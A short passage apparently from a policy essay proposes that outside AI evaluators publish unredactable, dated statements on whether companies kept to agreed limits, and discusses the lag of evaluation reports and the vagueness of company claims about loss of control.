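Companies could prevent this by letting evaluators publish, on fixed dates, a short statement that nobody can redact. The evaluator would report only that the company had kept to the limit, that the company had broken it, or that the evaluator could not tell. Such a statement would reveal little about capability, and the company would find it hard to excuse a missing one. METR, Apollo and Transluce have the right to disclose redactions or refused requests, which is a step in this direction.

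Reviews would have to appear soon after the models they cover. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared almost four months later, and the world's best model has recently held that position for only about seven weeks. Evaluators would also need a specific limit to check. Cotra considers most company claims about loss of control too vague to verify or disprove, and the September endorsements of a slower pace did not specify a speed.
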